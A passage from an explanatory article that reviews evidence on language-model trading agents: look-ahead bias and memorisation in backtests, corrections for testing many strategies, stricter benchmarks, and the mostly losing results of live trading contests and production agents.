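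Pure news predicted returns for up to 18 months, and the portfolio's gains did not shrink late in the sample. Didisheim and colleagues also dispute that large companies' share prices adjust to news faster. A portfolio of only large companies had a Sharpe ratio of 1.4, while a random selection of the same number of companies of all sizes had a ratio of 1.5. This suggests that the large-company portfolio had a lower ratio than the full portfolio mostly because it had fewer companies to spread risk over.

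The data end in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, so these results don't refute the idea that language models are reducing the edge. The embedding model is newer than most of the articles, so its training data may include text written after the trades. When the researchers switched to models trained only on text from before each trade, the results were somewhat weaker, though still better than those of any other published pattern they examined.

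Even if every trader used a language model, prices might not adjust at once, because different models can interpret the same news differently. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) find that disagreement between models delays the reaction of large companies' share prices to earnings announcements and increases trading volume. Their evidence includes periods when ChatGPT was down.

Together, the studies make it quite likely that language models can extract information from news that prices don't yet fully reflect. It is much less likely that someone could still get rich with the 2023 method of asking a model one question about a single headline and holding the position for one day. Newer models are presumably better at interpreting news than the GPT-4 of that time, but competitors can use them too.

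### How much money could the edge carry?

A strategy can have a high Sharpe ratio and still earn very little in dollars, because larger orders get worse prices. A common rule of thumb is that this price impact equals the stock's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's fraction of the day's trading volume. Suppose a small company's stock has a daily volatility of 4% and a daily trading volume of $3 million. After bad news, it drifts down another 0.70%, the average that Lopez-Lira and Tang found for small companies.

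| Size of short position | Price impact, selling and buying back | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.15% | $5.50 |
| $10,000 | 0.46% | $24 |
| $23,000 | 0.70% | 0 |
| $40,000 | 0.92% | −$90 |

The profit peaks at a position of about $10,000. A trader who found twenty such shares every day would make about $480 a day, or $120,000 a year, before paying to borrow the shares. The volatility and trading volume are assumptions, and the drift had probably shrunk by 2024. On these numbers, the strategy could support a person or pay for some computing, but a large fund couldn't put much money into it.

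Slower strategies could invest more money. The pure-news portfolio replaces about three quarters of its holdings each month, while the headline strategy replaces almost all of them every day. Didisheim and colleagues could reduce trading further by averaging six months of news, and the portfolio still beat every other pattern in their comparison at a cost of 10 basis points per dollar traded. But they assume the same cost however large the portfolio is, so their figures don't show at what size the profit would disappear. Simulated orders don't move prices, so only live trading can show what larger orders would cost.

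## How much reported trading skill is hindsight or luck?

Researchers usually test a trading strategy with a backtest, a simulation of how it would have done on past data. A backtest takes minutes instead of years and risks no money. But the researcher already knows what happened, and the model may know too. A backtest can show a large profit that a real account would not earn, either because the strategy used information that was not yet available at the time, or because the researcher tried many strategies and reported the luckiest one.

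### News that reaches the test too early

Two common causes of look-ahead bias are a language model's training data and data files that give the date of each headline but not the time.

Stock exchanges in New York close at 16:00, and many companies publish their results shortly afterwards. Suppose a share closes at $100, good results appear at 16:05, and the share opens at $103 the next morning and stays there. If a researcher matches news to prices by date, the simulated trader reads the results, then buys at the earlier closing price of $100 and gains 3%. A real trader who waited for the results and bought at the next open would pay $103 and gain nothing.

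Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the size of this error with a rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat expectations or raised its outlook, and sells it short after the opposite news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade when Wang matched 2026 headlines to prices by date and traded from one close to the next, but lost 6.7 when Wang used the minute of publication and traded at the next open. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, on which the rule earned 103.0 basis points per trade when matched by date and lost 8.3 when matched by publication time.

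Being able to buy at the early price matters more here than seeing the news early. Wang also let language-model agents see the evening's headlines before they decided, but made them buy at the next morning's price. Their returns did not measurably improve.

These errors are easy to miss even when researchers look for them. Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays each run on copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If this changes anything the agent saw up to that day, later information must have leaked in. Wang tested the check by planting leaks. In the 2026 data, it missed every leak that let in at most one day of the future, because the agents traded only every fifth day and the chosen days fell between those days. After Wang switched to days when the agents traded, the check caught all 48 planted leaks.

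### A model that remembers the test period

Correct timestamps on the data in a trading simulation don't prevent hindsight if the language model's training data cover events after the simulated date. A model with a 2024 training cutoff, meaning that its training data end that year, was probably trained on reports that Nvidia's shares soared in 2023. It could therefore choose to buy them in a simulation of January 2023 without any forecasting skill.

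*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much market history three leading models of the time had memorized. It used 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as what Nvidia's closing price was on 15 March 2022. The models averaged 85% on questions about prices, where only answers within 1% earned full marks, and 93% on questions about how shares had reacted to particular events.

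Li, Zeng and colleagues also ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, over six months in 2021 and six months in late 2024. The market rose 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later one. Memory of past prices would produce such a drop, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Sharpe ratios based on six months of returns are very imprecise, and five agents that use the same model to trade the same shares will tend to do badly together. The researchers write that the returns "evaporate", yet more than a third of each ratio remained. They also have their own trading system to promote as a solution.

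Another test altered the news and prices that agents saw for ten well-known shares. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. An agent that ignores its inputs may be recalling the answer, although some of the changes may not have justified a different prediction.

The paper's best evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the training data. The researchers gave two small models extra training on financial data about 30 large American companies from 2020 to 2022. On a test from the first half of 2022, which falls inside that period, one model's accuracy rose from 52% to 72% and the other's from 55% to 77%. On data the models had not seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth, so the extra training made them look much better in a backtest while making their forecasts worse.

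Remembering past price moves doesn't always make a model more profitable, though. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a mid-size OpenAI model, how individual shares moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. But when Wang gave it the usual market data, adding the companies' names did not improve its forecasts.

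Company names in headlines can even lower a strategy's simulated returns. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, had GPT-3.5 score headlines in the way Lopez-Lira and Tang did, then replaced the company names and had it score them again. In the period that GPT-3.5's training data covered, the strategy earned more without the names. Glasserman and Lin reason that a name can trigger the model's memory of what happened next, which raises the simulated return, but can also bring up general knowledge about the company that distracts from the headline. Since returns rose when both effects were removed, the distraction must have lowered returns more than the memory raised them. The difference was largest for big companies, about which GPT-3.5 presumably had the most general knowledge.

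### The best of many worthless strategies

If a researcher tests 100 worthless strategies, some of them will make money by chance. The best one will look skilful to anyone who doesn't know about the other 99. Fitting a strategy to accidents in past data in this way is called backtest overfitting. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), use an approximate formula for the Sharpe ratio that the best of *N* independent, worthless strategies should show:

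Expected best ≈ σ × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured Sharpe ratios across the strategies, γ is a constant of about 0.577, and *e* is about 2.718. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its average.

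If a researcher tests 100 strategies over one year and each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the measured annual ratios will vary by chance around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and 2.68, so the expected best ratio is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5, which would put a real fund among the best in the world.

Luck averages out over longer tests, because σ shrinks with the square root of the number of years.

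| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, six-month test | One-year test | Four-year test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

Some results are too good to be explained by picking the luckiest of many strategies. Lopez-Lira and Tang used GPT-4 to trade on news headlines, and their strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 over 32 months before trading costs. A researcher would have to test about a million worthless strategies to expect the best one to reach that ratio by luck.

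A person who writes strategies by hand may test a few dozen, while a language-model agent can write and test thousands. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that agents automate the search for signals but still have to show that a pattern is more than historical noise. Each new prompt, model or list of shares also counts as a try, and for the reader, so do other people's attempts. If fifty teams each test one agent and only the most successful publishes, readers see the best of fifty results.

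### Correcting for the number of tries

Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio compares a strategy's result with what luck would have produced:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the strategy's measured Sharpe ratio, SR₀ is the expected best from the formula above, and *T* is the number of returns in the test. If the returns are daily, both ratios must also be daily, which means dividing annual figures by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. Skewness, *s*, is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis, *k*, is higher when extreme returns are more common. The function Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which is roughly the confidence that the strategy is better than the luckiest of the worthless ones.

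A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.0 over one year and normally distributed returns (*s* = 0, *k* = 3) has a deflated ratio above 0.99 if the researcher tried no other strategy, because SR₀ is then 0. If the strategy was the best of 100, the deflated ratio is only 0.68. It would need a Sharpe ratio of about 4.2 to reach 0.95 after 100 tries.

The correction for skewness and kurtosis matters for strategies that make small, steady gains and occasionally lose a great deal. Their returns tend to have negative skewness and high kurtosis, which increase the denominator and make a positive result weaker evidence of skill.

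The method depends on researchers honestly reporting how many strategies they tried. If they report only 10 of the 100 tries, the deflated ratio in the example rises from 0.68 to 0.92. Even an honest researcher has to estimate how many tries were independent, because 100 versions of one strategy may be equivalent to only a few independent ones.

Few researchers adjust their results for the number of tries. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which included a trading test. Only 9% of the 75 adjusted any result this way. Another 31% reported the number of tries without adjusting for it, but more than half of those counts covered only repeated runs of the same setup. Half the papers deducted no trading costs, and the median test lasted 12 months.

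Thirteen papers gave a usable Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2.0, below the 2.5 expected from the best of 100 worthless strategies over a year. This doesn't prove that the strategies are worthless. Zhang concludes only that if they were, most of the published evidence couldn't show it. The audit also has weaknesses, since language models classified the papers and Zhang sells research tools in this field.

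### Famous shares and short tests

Many agents have also been tested on shares that were likely to do well. If a researcher in 2025 tests an agent on Tesla and Amazon, which are well known because they succeeded, the agent is very likely to do well over the long run. Leaving out companies that failed or shrank is called survivorship bias, and its effect can be large. The 56 shares in Wang's benchmark belong to today's largest American companies, and anyone who held equal amounts of them throughout 2020 would have made 40.1%, while a fund that tracked the S&P 500 index made 17.2%.

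*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a testing system called FinSABER to deal with these problems. Its data run from 2000 to 2024 and include companies that later disappeared from the stock exchange. By contrast, the original test of the FinMem agent covered five shares over six months, and that of TradingAgents three shares over three months.

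A later study first repeated FinMem's test on four of its shares for October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's reported gain on Tesla was 61.8%, but the repeat gained 19.9% with GPT-4o mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o. On Microsoft, the reported gain was 23.3%, while the repeats lost 7.1% and gained 12.8%. Differences in models and assumed costs may explain part of this, but a reliable strategy shouldn't depend on them so heavily.

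When Li, Kim and colleagues extended the tests to two decades and more than 100 shares, most of the reported advantage disappeared. The agents were too cautious when the market rose and took too much risk when it fell. They did badly even though nearly all of those years lie before the models' training cutoffs, so any effect of hindsight should have helped them.

### What was left in a stricter test

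Wang designed rta-bench-1 to prevent agents from seeing news early and to separate skill from market exposure. Agents start with $100,000 and choose stocks from the 56 large companies after every fifth trading day. They see only headlines published before the close, and the benchmark fills their orders at the next open and charges trading costs. The tests cover the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026.

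To find each run's alpha, Wang splits its daily return above the interest on cash as follows:

R = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + error

The four factors are the returns from holding the whole market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Each β measures the portfolio's exposure to one factor.

None of 91 runs of six models had a statistically significant alpha, the return left after accounting for market and style exposure. In the median run, that exposure accounted for 78% of the return, counting gains and losses by their absolute size. A single run is weak evidence, because its alpha would have had to reach about 14% a year to be significant. The average alpha across all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so any general edge was probably very small.

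Wang also replaced the share in each of the agents' decisions with a random one from the same industry on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions beat 54% of these random versions, compared with the 50% expected from an agent with no skill. In 2022 all six models lost less than the market, but only because they kept much of their money in cash. Their timing in 2020 was poor. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its lowest point in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

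The agents seemed to understand the news. They were about five times as likely to buy a share after good news about its earnings as when there was no good news. But by the time the market next opened, the remaining gain was too small to measure. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines. Lopez-Lira and Tang similarly found that the largest companies' prices had adjusted by the time the market opened.

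There are good reasons not to generalise too far from this study, which is a preprint by one author. It tested small and mid-size models, so stronger ones might do better. The agents answered once a week without tools or long-term memory, and the benchmark contains no small companies. Luck also made it hard to rank the models. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

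In *The Alpha Illusion* (2026), Ye and colleagues argue that people shouldn't treat the alpha reported for such agents as evidence that they are ready for real money. According to *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, in the newsletter harbourfrontquant, they recommend that a language model extract information from news and company filings, a separate statistical model make the forecasts, and other programs control risk and place orders. Wang's results give some support to this division. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain reduced its share holdings in all six comparisons, by about 30 percentage points, but no instruction made it better at choosing shares.

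### Trading around earnings and bad news

An agent that always reacts late to news might still profit by predicting it, or by buying when other traders overreact. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), a companion preprint on the same 56 companies, tested both ideas. Before each of 598 earnings announcements, agents could buy the company's shares, sell them short or do nothing. They received recent headlines and prices, and some also received competitors' results and short-selling data.

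The agents correctly predicted which way the share would move 47.3% to 54.5% of the time. They mostly bought, so their profits rose and fell with those of a rule that buys before every announcement. An ordinary statistical model using the same numbers did at least as well as every agent.

GPT-5.6 Luna did better when Wang gave it only the company's ticker symbol and the dates. It got the direction right for 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. The first figure is very unlikely to be chance, and memory is the obvious explanation because the model had no news or prices to read. The fall to 53.3% is less certain because only 137 announcements came after the cutoff, giving that figure a margin of error of about eight points.

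The comparison is clearer for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Before the model's cutoff, one version of the agent earned 32.6 basis points per announcement when it knew the company's name and 1.4 when it didn't. After the cutoff, it lost 25.5 basis points per announcement with the name, which was worse than its result without the name. Market conditions explain some of the drop, because buying before every announcement paid well in 2020 and lost money in 2026. But they can't easily explain why knowing the name stopped helping, because the agent was given the same announcements with and without names. The other models that Wang could compare showed little difference.

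Wang also tested agents on 409 days when a share fell by at least 3% after bad news. Each time, the agents could buy the share and hold it for 20 trading days. When the four-step Gemini agent knew the companies' names, it judged 368 of the 385 falls it assessed to be larger than the news justified, and it bought after 96% of all the falls. No agent's choices were reliably better than buying every time.

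### Hiding names, limiting dates and waiting

One way to keep a model from relying on memory is to hide details it might recognise. Wang's blind tests replace company names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescale prices so that each share starts at 100. Even so, a model may well recognise a market that loses a third of its value in 23 trading days as the crash of 2020. Hiding the name also removes legitimate knowledge, such as whether the company makes medicines or cars. After bad news, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, chose better shares when it knew the names, even for events after its training cutoff, which it couldn't have remembered. That result may be chance, but a model can do better on named tests than on blind ones without relying on memory.

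Another remedy is to train a model only on text from before the test. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) compared three ordinary models with three commercial ones, called Pitinf, whose knowledge is meant to end in January 2020. All six traded five large technology companies' shares in two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in late 2024. The table shows each return minus the return from holding the five shares, in percentage points.

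| Trader | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.4 | +3.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| Rule that buys recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 |

The ordinary models' advantage shrank sharply in the period their training data didn't cover, while the Pitinf models' results barely changed. However, the rule that buys recent losers, which has no training data, also did 10.8 points worse in 2024. Some of the ordinary models' decline could therefore come from a change in market conditions. Benhenda calls the study a proof of concept and recommends testing more shares and periods.

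A date-limited model for testing the distant past learns from less material, because there is less text from before 2000 than from before 2025. If it earns less than a newer model, as happened in Didisheim and colleagues' news study, the cause could be less hindsight or poorer understanding. A researcher also needs a separate model for each starting date and, with commercial models, has to trust the company's account of the training data. Researchers also learn little from the test about the newer model that someone plans to use.

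The cleanest remedy for hindsight is to test the agent on days after its training cutoff, ideally live, when the outcomes aren't yet known. But a live test can't be rerun, so a model released next year can't be tested live on this year's market. Luck also has a large effect on the results of short tests. Wang had only 75 earnings announcements that came after every model's cutoff, so an agent would have had to get more than 62.7% of them right for the result to be statistically significant.

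Comparing many agents in live trading also involves picking the best of many tries. If ten worthless agents trade for six months, the best should show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2, as in the earlier table. Longer trials reduce this problem only slowly. An agent with a true ratio of 1, which most investors would be very happy with, needs about four years of returns before its record is clearly better than zero. An agent with a true ratio of 0.5 needs about fifteen years, and by then its developers would have replaced the model many times.

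## What happens when language models trade live?

Live tests rule out hindsight, but the public ones have lasted only two weeks to a few months, which is too short to measure skill precisely. In most of them, the typical model lost money or earned less than someone who bought the same assets and kept them.

### Alpha Arena

The startup Nof1 ran the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, in two rounds in late 2025. In the first, six models each received $10,000 in real money and traded perpetual futures on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid for just over two weeks. These contracts follow the price of a coin and allow high leverage. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, all six models had the same prompt and saw only numerical market data, not news.

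ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that the six models together turned $60,000 into $42,298, a loss of 30%. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ($5,799), Gemini 2.5 Pro ($5,445), Grok ($4,208) and GPT-5 ($4,126) lost between 42% and 59%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a slightly higher loss of 63% for GPT-5. Nof1 found that small changes to the prompt affected the results, so a different wording might have produced a different winner.

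The second round, called season 1.5, moved to American technology stocks. Eight models each received $10,000 in each of four contests, for a total of 32 accounts. Across the contests, the models were asked to use a variety of signals, trade defensively, react to their rivals' results, and use high leverage. After two weeks, only six of the 32 accounts were profitable and about a third of the total money had been lost, according to a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor in May 2026.

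The winner was Grok 4.20, then unreleased. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, wrote in a post quoted by ForkLog (2025) that it gained 12% on average and made money in all four contests. If Azhang and Bloomberg count the same period, the other seven models made a profit in only two of their 28 accounts. Grok's four profits are weaker evidence than they look because all four accounts traded the same kind of stocks in the same two weeks.

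Two weeks is a very short test, since even a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 3 would lose money in about 28% of two-week periods. But if each of the 32 accounts had independently had a 50% chance of making a profit, the chance of six or fewer doing so would have been less than 1 in 3,000. The accounts weren't independent, so one bad week for technology stocks could have hurt most of them. Even so, losing a third of the money that quickly is hard to explain without leverage, trading costs or both.

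Some models traded a lot. In the contest that showed models their rivals' results, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. If each trade were for $10,000 and cost 0.05%, or $5, Grok's trades would cost $790 in total and Qwen's would cost $7,090, most of its starting money.

Azhang told Bloomberg, "LLMs can't really make money by themselves". He planned a second season in which the models could search the web, think for longer and use more data. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a review from late November, still covers only two seasons.

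### Currencies, shares and prediction markets

Researchers have run similar tests in other markets. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a trial at the University of Hong Kong that began in April 2026, with ten models trading mainly currencies. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 models trade American shares and contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market. A Polymarket contract pays $1 if a given event happens, such as a recession, so its price is an estimate of that event's probability. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, which combines four agent designs with five models.

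| Trial | Money | Length | Assets | Returns | Return from holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | $100,000 per model | 6 weeks | Currencies, S&P index, precious metals | −15.1% to +9.9% | Not given |
| LiveTradeBench, shares | Simulated | 50 trading days | 15 American shares | +1.8% to +6.3% | Not in the main results |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | Simulated | 50 trading days | 10 contracts | −57.6% to +20.5% | Not in the main results |
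| Agent Market Arena | Simulated | 2 months | Tesla, BioMarin, bitcoin, ether | −12.7% to +10.7% | +14.8% |

The last row shows averages across the four assets, calculated from the results for each one.

In Hong Kong, Qwen gained 9.9% and DeepSeek lost 15.1%. Jiang, Li and colleagues report in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* that Qwen, Kimi and Seed were the most successful models, GLM and GPT roughly broke even, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude had larger losses. The university doesn't state whether the money was real, and its announcement names Qwen as the most profitable model in one part and Kimi in another.

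Currencies can't all rise against each other, because when the euro gains against the dollar, the dollar falls against the euro. The natural comparison is therefore with holding cash, and at least half of the models did about as well as that or worse. The differences between the models may be luck. If ten traders had no skill and an annual volatility of 25%, the best and worst would typically end about 26 percentage points apart after six weeks. The best and worst models in the trial ended 25 points apart. The 25% volatility is an assumption, but it is plausible for traders using leverage.

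In LiveTradeBench, all 21 models made money on shares. They couldn't sell short, so their gains probably came mostly from a rising market. To test whether the models were guessing, Yu, Li and You calculated what each would have earned if its decisions had been carried out a few days late. For shares, a two-day delay improved returns by 0.03%, so the timing of the decisions seems to have added almost nothing over that span. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 models lost money, but longer delays reduced returns by about 2%, which is some evidence that the models were responding to real information.

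Qian and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that their agents can "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies". A person who split their money equally between the four assets and held them would have beaten all 20 combinations of agent design and model. No combination beat holding Tesla, whose shares rose 46.9% while the best agent made 40.8% on them. Sixteen beat holding BioMarin, the one asset that fell, but only two beat holding bitcoin and five beat holding ether. All five that beat ether used the same design, HedgeFundAgent, whose returns were identical whichever model it ran on.

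Qian and colleagues highlight a Sharpe ratio of 2.45 for an agent trading bitcoin. That agent gained 0.44% in two months, less than the 0.66% from buying and holding bitcoin, and its ratio was high only because its returns barely varied. The study's return formula also leaves out trading costs, and it records a return of zero for any day when an agent chose to hold its current position, as if the agent owned nothing.

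AI-Trader, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, covers American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies. According to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), its conclusion is that general intelligence doesn't translate into trading ability. The paper also cites StockBench, in which most agents failed to beat holding the shares of the Dow Jones index over four months. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) calls this the consistent finding for shares. The blogger Jim Moran, who tracked 11 such contests, told Bloomberg that at least one model made money in each, but the median model did so in only two.

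### Agents that trade for the public

The largest record of language models trading live comes from DX Research Group, which builds trading agents for the public. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate groups of agents that are easy to confuse.

In the first, DX Terminal Pro, users put real money into 3,505 accounts. For 21 days in February and March 2026, a Qwen model traded 12 memecoins, tokens that people buy mostly because of jokes and fashions, in each account. The median account ended with 49% of its starting value, and only 16.2% of accounts made a profit.

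The rules made it difficult to do well. The organisers removed the weakest token from time to time, and every purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so an agent that bought and sold with its whole balance 15 times would lose half of it even if prices never moved. The agents averaged about 86 transactions each, but the average transaction was only about $67, so it's unclear how much of the typical loss came from fees. Users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so either larger accounts did better than the typical one or a few accounts won a great deal.

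The agents also made trading more expensive for each other. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. They all ran on the same model and watched the same market, so many made the same decision and bought at prices that the others had just pushed up.

The second group, called DXAP, traded perpetual futures from June to August 2026, mostly with $10,000 of pretend money at live prices. In a four-day comparison of 353 trades by agents and 16,009 by human retail traders, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for the humans. This result doesn't describe six months of trading with users' money. The human traders also came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may overrepresent successful traders.

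If the 353 trades were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way. But trades opened on the same day tend to succeed or fail together, and Barton and colleagues warn that ignoring this makes the margin about 2.5 times too small. The corrected margin of about 13 points would be larger than the difference between the agents and the humans, although the researchers report that their main findings hold in tests that account for this correlation.

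The losses over a longer period are more convincing. From 8 June to 26 July, the agents lost $217,000 at a common fee rate, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. They always traded at the quoted price, so they would probably have lost more with real orders.

### Agents with their own tokens

Yu, Zhao and Sui studied AI agents in decentralized finance (DeFi), where smart contracts rather than firms handle trading, lending and borrowing. Many of the projects behind these agents also sell their own token to the public. The token's price depends on what the next buyer will pay, which may have little to do with how well the agent trades. The token of an agent called Axelrod reached a total value of $22.7 million, while the agent's trading fund never held more than $2,244.

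Researchers examined ten projects in detail and found that only three traded with pooled money, including Alpha Arena. Even when the researchers could see every transaction on a blockchain, they couldn't tell whether a program or a person had started it. The team behind ElizaOS, one of the main tools for building AI agents, told them that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

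In a further analysis of 11 projects, the trading funds were up $34.3 million on paper by the end of February 2026, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens were down $191.7 million in total. About 62% of the wallets lost money, and the top 1% of the winning wallets accounted for 81% of the gains. The tokens fell 93% on average from their peaks. Solana, the cryptocurrency a cautious investor in the same market might have held instead, fell 54% from its highest to its lowest point.

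The funds' gains are weak evidence of trading skill because the funds mostly hold small, rarely traded tokens, and selling many of them would lower their prices. Some early buyers made a fortune, including one who made $158.2 million in profit, but the money came from other people's enthusiasm for AI agents. An agent that attracted such enthusiasm could raise money without being good at trading.

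### Why the agents lost

Most professional fund managers also fail to beat the market, so these losses are weak evidence that language models lack a world model. It's more informative to look for mistakes that a trader who understood the consequences would avoid.

Barton and colleagues found that the DXAP agents' median leverage was 5 for both the least volatile assets and the most volatile, which were almost six times as volatile. When a leveraged trader's losses have used up most of their deposit, the exchange closes the position, which is known as liquidation. Only 3.2% of positions were liquidated, but they accounted for 74% of the total losses on losing trades.

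When the researchers told the agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation, the agents stated the distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but they chose the same position sizes as before. They could evidently work out the danger but didn't act on it. Users also had a large influence on the agents' leverage, which increased with the risk setting the user chose and stayed close to any figure the user named in the instructions.

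Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, studies the same issue in a simulated stock market where every trader is a language model. Each agent has a strategy in its prompt and places orders against the others, so their trading alone sets prices. According to Clayton in *Paper of the Day*, the agents can carry out structured strategies and occasionally cause bubbles. Reportedly, they keep following their instructions even when this loses money. The simulation can't show whether an agent would profit in a real market, but it's a reason to interpret live results carefully, since an agent may lose money because it faithfully follows a bad strategy.

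Leverage can turn a harmless strategy into a losing one. Suppose a price has no trend and alternates between rising 2% one day and falling 2% the next for 20 days. An investor without leverage ends with 99.6% of their money. An agent that resets its leverage to 5 every day alternates between gaining 10% and losing 10%, so it keeps 99% of its money over each pair of days and ends with 90.4%.

Better exit rules would have helped the DXAP agents. Automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points, mostly by preventing liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tried would have made the agents profitable, so the set-up wasn't the only problem.

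The agents also tended to buy whatever had just gone up. The assets they chose had moved an average of 1.4% in the direction of the trade over the previous four hours, then moved about 0.07% against it over the next four, which is small enough to be chance. Chen and colleagues found that models forecasting share prices also extrapolated past trends too strongly. This looks like a real gap in the models' knowledge of markets, although many human investors do the same.

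So far there is little sign that more capable models trade better, though we would expect them to if poor understanding were the main problem. In LiveTradeBench, the models' scores on a general ranking had almost no correlation with their returns on shares (0.05). The correlation with returns on Polymarket was negative (−0.38), but with only 21 models it wasn't statistically significant.

Barton and colleagues also gave 416 situations recorded from live trading to three newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the most recent frontier model in any of these studies. The three models' decisions were practically identical in quality. When the models had to trade, their choices ranked almost exactly where random ones would. Claude Fable 5 was more consistent than the two Qwen models when given the same situation again, but it cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheaper of them.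 These were replays over seven days of market data, so they can't show what any of the models would earn over a year.

### Signs of ability

The evidence is better for AI systems that forecast events. Wilson and Bash reported that human professionals still beat the bots in the forecasting platform Metaculus's tournaments in early 2025, but an AI reportedly won one of the platform's seasonal Cups in 2026. Predicting elections, wars and economic data better than the other entrants takes a good model of the world, and language models are supposed to struggle with such unpredictable events.

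Forecasting well is easier than profiting from it, because the price may already reflect the forecast, as with the contract on the biased coin. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha tests whether ten models can predict the direction of companies' earnings estimates. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT was right 68% of the time, the best result so far. An agent could use such predictions in a larger strategy, but Wang's agents couldn't reliably predict how shares would move after earnings announcements.

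A few trading results are less impressive than they first look. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a system that combines language models with momentum rules. Their simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. However, the account ran on fixed backup rules instead of the language models' judgement, and it fell further from its peak than the fund did. In the researchers' reconstruction of what the models would have done, letting the models decide how much cash to hold gave about the same return as holding a constant amount.

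According to Bloomberg, quantitative firms already use language models to interpret news and hedge funds use them to draft memos, but people usually keep control of trades with real money. *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* reports that the trading firm Optiver gave language models the exam it gives its interns. The models had learned the basics of trading but still fell short. Moran thinks the agents in public contests would do better inside a good hedge fund, where they would have private research and cheaper trades.

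Successful trading agents may also be harder to observe than failed ones. Alexander Izydorczyk, who formerly led data science at the hedge fund Coatue, writes in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that the public results so far are "indistinguishable from random". But he expects anyone who finds a profitable method to keep it secret, since publishing it would attract competitors. The public record is therefore better evidence about cheap, simple agents than about the best private ones. It is also somewhat biased toward success, because many contests are run by startups that sell trading tools and would like to show a winner.

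### A test that could settle it

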